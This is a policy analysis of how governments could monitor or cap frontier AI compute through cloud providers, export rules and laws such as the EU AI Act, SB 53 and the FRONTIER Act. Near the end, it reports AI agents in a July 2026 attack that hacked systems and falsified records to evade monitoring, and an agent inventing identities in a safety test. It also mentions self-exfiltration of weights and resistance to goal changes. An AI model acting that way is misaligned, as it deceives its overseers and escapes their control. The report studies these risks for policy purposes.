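No official estimate of the number of AI customers seems to exist. American officials could argue that the reports on training would at first apply to only "a handful of foreign companies", as Allison and Triolo put it. The number of chips gives a rough upper limit on large training runs worldwide. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for 2,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP if the chips did nothing else. The real number is far smaller, because most chips do other work. The median forecast mentioned earlier was 81 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and some developers will have built several of them, so a rule that covered only such runs would probably affect a few dozen customers.

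A provider can't always separate training from other work, so it might count everything a customer does, and more customers would then pass 10^26 FLOP. A company that kept about 8,000 H100s busy all year would pass it even if it only ran a chatbot. This might bring the total to a few hundred customers, many of whom would have to explain only once what they use the chips for.

An identity check for ordinary cloud accounts would affect far more customers, since millions of companies rent from the cloud. The 2024 proposal applied this check only to foreigners, but ITIF points out that a foreigner could claim to be American, so providers would have to ask Americans for proof too. Most of the loss of privacy under the proposal would have come from this check. The reports on AI training, which matter more for preventing loss of control, would have affected very few people by comparison.

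### Small providers and foreign customers

The best available cost figure is also for the general identity check. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would affect up to 1,837 providers and resellers and cost them up to $170 million a year, as Data Breach Today reported. That averages about $92,500 each, which is less than 0.1% of a large provider's $140 million contract but 9% of the revenue of a web-hosting company that brings in $1 million a year. Small firms might pay less than the average, but some costs, such as writing a procedure and certifying it each year, don't shrink much with the size of the business. i2Coalition, the trade body behind *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), has mostly small and medium-sized members, which helps explain its interest in the rule.

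A government worried about loss of control could exempt nearly all of these firms, because they don't have enough chips for a frontier training run. It could also put the main duty on the developer. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a separate American proposal of this kind, which would have required reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large cluster, but not from small web hosts.

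ITIF expects the checks to drive some law-abiding foreign customers away from American providers, because they would have to wait for approval and wouldn't want Washington to know how they use the cloud. Allison and Triolo say that a rule imposed by the United States alone could help European politicians who already want to favour local providers, but they doubt that such complaints would stop the policy.

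How many customers would leave depends on what they rent. A company with an online shop can choose from hundreds of hosts, but one that needs 25,000 advanced chips in one place has few alternatives, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A broad rule would therefore mostly drive away customers that officials have the least reason to watch. A narrow rule would drive away fewer customers, but each loss would matter more, because a frontier developer that moved to a country without monitoring would no longer appear in the records.

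Not monitoring the cloud has drawbacks too. Shenzhen University used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that it could not legally have bought. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* says this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The case concerns export controls, not loss of control, but it shows how little anyone outside the provider may know about a customer.

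### Would the largest developers benefit?

The heads of large AI companies have sometimes asked for regulation. Bernabei and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify the use of compute. They take this as an encouraging sign that companies would cooperate. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can, and it often has experts who can help write the technical definitions.

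Altman's statement fits both explanations, so the cost to each developer is a more useful guide. Suppose preparing the reports on a training run costs $1 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in rented chips, so the reports would add 0.7%. Developers below the threshold would pay nothing, which would give them a small advantage over larger rivals. Regulatory capture is therefore a weak objection to a reporting duty with a high threshold.

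The concern about competition becomes stronger if officials lower the threshold to keep track of a particular dangerous ability. In the earlier example, the threshold fell to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. At the same rental price, a run of that size costs about $520,000, so the reports would cost nearly twice as much as the training. Only a company with other sources of income could easily afford that. Unless the government also simplified the reports, perhaps to a one-page form for smaller runs, lowering the threshold would protect the largest developers from competition.

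A licensing requirement would benefit large developers more than a reporting requirement would. A company can begin training before officials read its report, but a company waiting for a licence may have to pay for idle staff and chips. An established developer can rely on revenue from its existing products during the wait. It may also persuade officials to adopt its own safety methods as the standard, which would force newcomers to copy them or prove that other methods work equally well.

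### Regulating the cloud as a utility

Some people who want to regulate the cloud worry more about the companies that own the data centres than about AI escaping control. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) compares cloud computing to railways, telephones and electricity, which American law has long treated differently from ordinary businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about as large a share of the cloud market as the three largest American airlines have of theirs (63%), and a much larger share than the three largest banks have of theirs (35%). Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider, partly because providers charge them to move their data out.

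Amazon, Microsoft and Google also compete with their own customers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that cloud companies favored large firms they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips. Ramzanali would make the three companies separate their cloud businesses from their other businesses, much as earlier laws stopped railways from owning coal mines. He would also require providers to treat similar customers alike, let them move their data without charge, and make their systems work with those of competitors. His remaining proposals are limits on foreign ownership, official status as critical infrastructure, and customer checks.

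American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* objects that large cloud companies are efficient and keep costs down, and that regulators can use existing antitrust law against particular abuses. The dispute is mostly about prices and innovation, but its outcome would also affect monitoring.

Ramzanali's plan offers only limited support for monitoring AI. He wants Congress to tell the Commerce Department to finish the 2024 rule but remove the reports on AI training, which he notes civil-society groups had criticised as impractical and unsupported by proven risks. The rule would keep the customer checks, which affect the most customers, but lose the part that deals with frontier models.

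Some of his other measures would still make monitoring more trustworthy. A cloud company that no longer owned shares in AI developers would have less reason to protect a customer from the regulator. The duty to treat customers alike and his requirement that providers publish their policies on refusing service would make it harder for them to cut off a rival and claim safety as the reason. But easier movement between providers would help a customer split a training run among several of them, so the regulator would need to combine their records.

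### What could someone do with a full view of computing?

Today each provider knows only its own customers. Combining those records would create a central register of large computing jobs, showing who was training models, where and on what scale across a whole country. An official could warn a favoured company that a rival had begun a large run, or sell the information to investors. A government could look for training runs by its political opponents or by foreign companies it wanted to hold back. A spy who stole the register would know where the most valuable models were about to appear, which would make theft of those models, and so loss of control, more likely.

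Cloud companies could also abuse what they know about their customers. Ramzanali says they already use non-public data to copy customers' products. A monitoring law that made them collect more data about each job would give them more to copy from, unless it also kept the records from staff who develop competing products.

The power to cut customers off is more dangerous than the register alone. Under the 2024 proposal, the American government could have ordered a provider to close a foreign customer's account or refuse to open one. Allison and Triolo say other governments might worry about this power if they don't clearly understand how officials would decide to use it. Someone who abused it could close an account to stop a competitor's work or to silence a news service that runs on it. A measure meant to prevent loss of human control over AI could therefore give a few people power over everyone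 else who uses it.

Collecting less data reduces this risk, because nobody can misuse information that was never collected. A law could limit the register to the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the total compute, and require officials to delete entries after a few years. One office could hold the register and another could order suspensions, so that no single official had both powers. An outside inspector could check a log of everyone who had searched the register and publish the number of searches each year.

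Suspensions need their own safeguard, because a judge may take too long if an AI system is already attacking other computers. The law could let officials suspend an account for up to three days and then require them to convince a court. For the customer with 25,000 chips, a mistaken three-day suspension would cost $3.6 million in idle rent. The law could require the government to repay that money, which would give officials a reason to be careful.

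Independent oversight works only if the overseers have enough expertise and can refuse improper government requests. A country with weak courts could copy the monitoring without the safeguards. Collecting little data is therefore the more dependable protection, but Lu notes that the facts easiest to measure without invading privacy may not be the ones most closely related to danger.

### Why other countries distrust American oversight

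Most of the large providers are American, so a scheme that relied on them would give the US government information about other countries' AI. Dependence on these providers is widespread in Britain, where 95% of public-sector organisations spent money with the big American cloud companies in the financial year 2023/24, according to figures quoted by Computer Weekly.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the servers are abroad, and a court can forbid the company from telling the customer. The act doesn't require companies to break encryption if they lack the keys. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was up for renewal when the Computer Weekly article appeared, lets the government require "technical assistance" from a provider and gives the foreigners it targets no protection. Europe's highest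 court has twice struck down agreements on sending data to the United States because of that section. A promise that American judges would protect the privacy of compute records is therefore unlikely to reassure European companies.

French experts advising President Macron also warned that the American plans of 2023 could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. France had a commercial interest in this argument, since it hoped that the French company Mistral would catch up. But the arrangement was one-sided, because Mistral's training runs on an American cloud would have appeared in reports to Washington, while nobody would have reported OpenAI's runs to Paris.

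Allison and Triolo propose a design that would remove much of this imbalance. Each developer would report to its own government, and governments would exchange selected information under agreed rules. An American cloud company would only confirm that its customer had filed a report, without routinely passing the details to Washington. The company would still be a check on developers that tried to hide a run, but it would no longer supply one country with intelligence. The arrangement would depend on each government disclosing information about its own companies to the others, which it might not do if it hoped those companies would win a race.

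Reaching such an agreement could also take a long time. Bernabei and colleagues point out that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and President Eisenhower's speech that started serious talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. Allison and Triolo would begin with a small group of allies, which would be quicker but would leave out China. They think China is more likely to join a scheme that many countries have designed than one that comes directly from the United States.

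## What does the law already require of cloud companies and AI developers?

No international scheme for monitoring compute exists, so current requirements come from the European Union, individual countries and a few American states. The laws that deal with loss of control apply to AI developers. The rules for cloud companies serve other purposes, mainly keeping American chips from Chinese companies and keeping banks' computers running. None of these rules requires a cloud company to tell a government that a customer has begun a frontier training run.

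| Rule | Who has to act | Main purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Safety, including loss of control | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency about catastrophic risks, including loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
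| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Frontier safety | The legislature passed it in 2026 |
| White House accord | Six AI and chip companies | Self-policing | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | A bill in a House committee |
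| US remote-access rule | Chip sellers and data centres abroad | Export control | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Three US chip bills | Makers and sellers of chips and chipmaking machines | Export control | Congressional leaders have agreed to put them in the defence bill |
| UK rules on critical third parties | Cloud companies that the Treasury designates | Financial stability | In force since January 2025 |

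### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer with 25,000 H100s would pass it on the twelfth day of its 116-day run. But because it planned to use ten times the threshold, it would know before the run started that it would pass it, and would have to notify the Commission by the end of the run's second week.

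The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

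The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control" and models that copy themselves, but the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that signs the code must assess this risk, along with those of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for every model above the threshold. The code also names possible causes of a loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer must report it within five days.

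Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

The Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, which is its main weakness for preventing loss of control. The Commission expects a developer to manage risks from the start of training, so the Act covers a model that is being prepared for release. It probably doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research and never means to sell.

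### State laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe each new model's risks when they release it. A model "evading the control" of its developer or user counts as a catastrophic risk if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

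California's SB 53 partly fills the gap that the EU leaves. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But they have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so officials might never hear about the near misses that would help them prevent a worse incident.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois then passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

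The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the head of EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order repeals nothing, but federal pressure can lead states to change their laws without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits against the earlier law.

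The administration's answer for frontier models is an accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that found an auditor's advice too expensive could ignore it and suffer only some damage to its reputation.

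### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to set national rules for AI developers. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, including those in later stages of training, and adds duties as a developer's revenue and spending rise.

| Tier | How a developer qualifies | Main duties |
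|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
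| Very large | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess its safeguards |

The FRONTIER Act would set heavier penalties than California's SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. The Act would allow up to that amount for each day a violation lasts, so hiding one incident for a month could cost $30 million. The Commerce Secretary could also temporarily suspend a model in an emergency, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

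To prevent conflicts of interest, the bill also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That would rule out Google and Amazon as auditors of Anthropic, for example, though either company may know more about Anthropic's computing than any outside auditor. The bill gives cloud companies no duties unless they develop frontier models themselves.

Two details could weaken it. First, the outside organisation has to judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A very profitable model could pass that test despite a risk that most people would refuse, because the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits while everyone would share the danger. Second, officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it to keep up with better algorithms.

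In November, Trahan published a revised outline that, according to Politico, would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Someone who thinks automated AI research is the most likely route to a loss of control should probably care more about this addition than about anything in the original bill. But Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

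They also differ on state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. Her new outline would override only weaker state laws. Technology companies want a single standard, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the trade group assumed, so the estimate is of little use in judging the cost of complying with frontier safety laws.

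The bill will expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but any law will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing proposals, including bills to ban superintelligence or require a way to shut AI systems down. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's milder framework, developers would promptly report any loss of control over autonomous agents.

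### Earlier plans for cloud companies

American officials have tried three times to involve cloud companies in overseeing AI training.

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters, also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
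- The Commerce Department proposed those rules in January 2024 but never finished them.
- California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

SB 1047, a California bill, came closest to regulating cloud companies specifically to prevent loss of control. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They would have had to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to train one, and keep the records for seven years. They would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than where people used them. Scott Wiener,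 the state senator who wrote it, left the cloud duties out of SB 53, which he wrote the following year.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's proposal was a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so cloud companies would not have had to report AI training by American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The American rule on remote access

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of them. Demand rose in those countries as it fell in China, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

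In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an interim final rule against this practice. This means that the rule took effect at once and BIS will consider public comments afterwards. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

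The rule applies to advanced chips going to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau, or in China or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS decides each application individually.

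#### What 12,000,000 units means

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). For each chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would reach that threshold. Because the threshold is set in TPP rather than in number of chips, it doesn't become looser as chips get faster.

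At 40% utilization, 750 H100s deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would take 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 10.6 years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company that stays below the limit therefore can't train a frontier model at one of these data centres quickly enough to be useful. It can still run many agents there. Aguirre estimates that 750 H100s could run between 30 and 300 copies of a GPT-4-generation model at human speed.

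BIS applies its limit to the total computing power a data centre provides to all customers covered by the restrictions, not to each customer's use. Two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each in the same building would together exceed the limit. One company renting 700 in each of ten unconnected buildings, 7,000 in total, might not exceed the limit at any of them. BIS tries to prevent this by counting "linked data centers" as one if they share work over a network. A single training run spread over the ten sites would probably link them, but ten separate jobs might not.

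#### Checking the customer's customers

A chipmaker often doesn't know who will rent its chips. Under the rule, the chipmaker has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, and keep the answers for BIS. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the chipmaker knows about a forbidden use, unless the chipmaker resolves the doubt before shipping.

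The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre installs chips for permitted customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. These systems may rank or filter existing content but may not generate new content, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it gives customers a reason to mislabel their work. A provider that can't see the code would find it hard to confirm that the chips ran only a recommender.

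Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller sends BIS a monthly report. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), the reports include the product, the quantity, the destination, and the parent companies of everyone involved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of countries, but only transactions among certain approved companies are exempt there. The reports will give officials a partial register of advanced chips in those countries. Malaysia also plans to require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

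The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them. A Chinese company that wanted to rent 25,000 H100s in Texas would need no licence under it.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS has changed its position on rented computing several times.

| Date | BIS's position |
|---|---|
| Earlier guidance | Renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer |
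| October 2023 | Sellers may not send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China; nothing explicit about renting |
| May 2025 | Supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms is a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use |
| November 2026 | Renting above the limit needs a licence, and the 2023 rule already covered some rentals |

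Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the May 2025 position, and the law firms' accounts of the new rule describe the other positions.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt BIS's authority. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control access to chips through the cloud. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule could ask why BIS needed a new power if, as it now claims, it already had it.

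BIS can answer that it is regulating hardware rather than a service. Export law has long allowed it to require a licence when a seller knows a buyer will put a product to a forbidden use. In the new rule, that use is renting too much computing power to certain companies. This seems a good answer for chips that an American company has yet to ship. It is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre, because BIS calls a change of customers a "transfer" within the country even though the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

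BIS's claim that the 2023 rule covered rentals is even weaker. BIS now reads "for an entity" to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Companies had reason to rely on the earlier guidance, so a court might accept the new limit but refuse to punish anyone for what they did before it.

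#### What the rule is for

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Its announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule doesn't require customers to test models, report incidents or supervise AI agents. An American company can rent any number of chips in Malaysia without telling BIS what it is training.

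The government's recent record also points to commercial and strategic motives. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier for Chinese buyers to get licences for Nvidia's H200. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments. If officials had mainly feared an uncontrollable AI system, they would probably not have approved so many chips in the spring and then restricted the rental of 750 in the autumn.

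The rule could still make later monitoring easier. Data centres in many countries will have to learn who owns their customers and count how much computing power each group uses. They'll have to do so for customers with less than a hundredth of the computing power that would have triggered SB 1047's cluster duties. A government that wanted to monitor frontier training could ask for the same kind of records about a different set of customers.

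The same rule also removed an export control on the models themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes its aim as keeping advanced models from malicious actors. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and has now formally rescinded it.

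### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, is one of three export-control bills likely to become law as part of the annual defence act. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that the last committee chairman who needed to approve the bills had done so.

The Match Act restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China after a period for American officials to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern. It also has provisions against renting chips abroad. On December 1, Lau and colleagues described the sales ban as permanent, but three days later Eastland wrote that it would last at least 18 months.

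If the remote-access provisions pass, Congress will have given the government the power that BIS claimed in November, which may settle much of the argument about BIS's authority, at least for the future. Data centre companies that expect to challenge the rule therefore have a better chance of winning if they do so before the defence act passes.

Nvidia has started monitoring chips before the law requires it to. On November 30, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software, which can show American auditors where a chip is. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement weakens that objection, but it doesn't show that the software would work if an owner tried to falsify a chip's location.

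The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the main argument against these bills, which is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected market in which to improve its own chips. That would also matter for loss of control, because American chip records can reveal less about what Chinese developers are training as those developers use more chips that no American law covers.

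### Britain supervises the cloud for a different reason

British law also regulates cloud companies, but to protect the financial system. If many banks rely on one provider, its failure could stop payments across the country. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate such a provider as a critical third party, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the services it sells to financial firms. The provider must test its plans for severe disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators and affected firms.

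These powers are useful for overseeing cloud providers. Regulators can demand information, send in outside experts and, in the worst case, stop a provider from serving financial firms. But they have no reason to ask whether a customer is training a frontier model, because a training run that escaped human control would concern them only if it disrupted a financial firm.

A financial regulator wants cloud providers to keep services running through almost anything, while an AI regulator would want them to be able to cut off a dangerous customer within minutes. These aims can conflict. If one account ran both a bank's payments and an AI agent that was attacking other computers, the provider would need to know which duty came first. Providers could mostly avoid this problem by separating large AI jobs from other services in advance.

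### How these rules apply to the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack is a good test of under which laws officials would learn that people were losing control of an AI system. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and most were copies of an unreleased research model.

California's SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is large enough for it to apply if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The duty to report a loss of control would not have applied, because it requires death or injury. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents did falsify records. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion for tests applies.

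In Europe, the research model was probably exempt because nobody could buy it. The Commission could have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but that model played only a small part in the attack, and the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until August, a few weeks later.

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to requiring a report. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control even if no one was hurt, and the bill covers internal models. But it doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could shut the agents down once it noticed them. A definition that included any period when agents acted outside their limits without the developer's knowledge would remove that argument and cover all three of the summer's disclosures.

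None of the cloud rules would have helped. Even if OpenAI had run the agents on rented chips in Malaysia, the remote-access rule would not have required a licence, because the customer, OpenAI, has its headquarters in San Francisco.

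## Should governments cap or halt large-scale AI computing?

Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer can train a model of any size if it meets conditions such as testing and disclosure. A cap or a ban would stop the developer even if it met every condition. People have drafted such limits since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adapted principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

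### What four proposals would limit

In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for countries to cap the compute used to train and run AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no legal limit and expect rival states to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them.

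| Proposal | What it would limit | How soon 25,000 H100s would reach the limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP in total for any model; 10^20 FLOP per second for any running system | About 3 years and 2 months | National governments, helped by locks built into chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that would bring superintelligence closer | 28 hours | A council of the United States and China, with inspectors |
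| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; work on models of 10^25 FLOP or more, until safety rules exist | 12 days | A new federal department |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any project that a rival state finds threatening | No fixed amount | Rival states' spies, hackers and armed forces |

Aguirre's training cap is ten times California's reporting threshold. He wants it to rule out a runaway superintelligence, and admits that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent less powerful systems that could still disrupt society. For those he relies mainly on liability. Developers would have to pay for any harm done by a highly capable, general and autonomous system, even if they had been careful.

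Aguirre's second cap is also generous, though it covers running systems, which most compute rules ignore. Based on his estimate of the compute each copy needs to match human speed, the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second could run between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of a GPT-4-generation model. If each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board needed as much compute as one of these copies, together they used between 1% and 12% of the limit. If officials counted them as one system, they would still have passed 10^18 FLOP per second, the level at which Aguirre wants developers to report.

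MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times lower. Renting enough chips for that much computing costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Companies could keep running existing models but, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability needs, and better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

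### What the American bill would pause and ban

Sources date the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act differently because its sponsors announced it before introducing it. On September 3, 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming". The sponsors' later statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, announces its introduction on September 23. The House version followed a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

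The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. This ban goes further than a cap on new training. Unless the bill makes an exception, a developer that found dangerous behavior in its model could not retrain the model to remove it.

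The permanent ban is harder to apply because it depends on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, but their September 23 statement uses "exceeds" and "most domains". A model that matched people at many office tasks might be illegal under only the first wording. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans what it calls precursors of superintelligence, which include the ability to deceive people. The agent that invented identities in the AI Security Institute's test arguably had that ability already. Because some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, Congress would need to define these terms much more carefully.

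Sanders had earlier proposed a different kind of halt with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would slow the growth of computing power but still let developers train any model they could on their existing chips.

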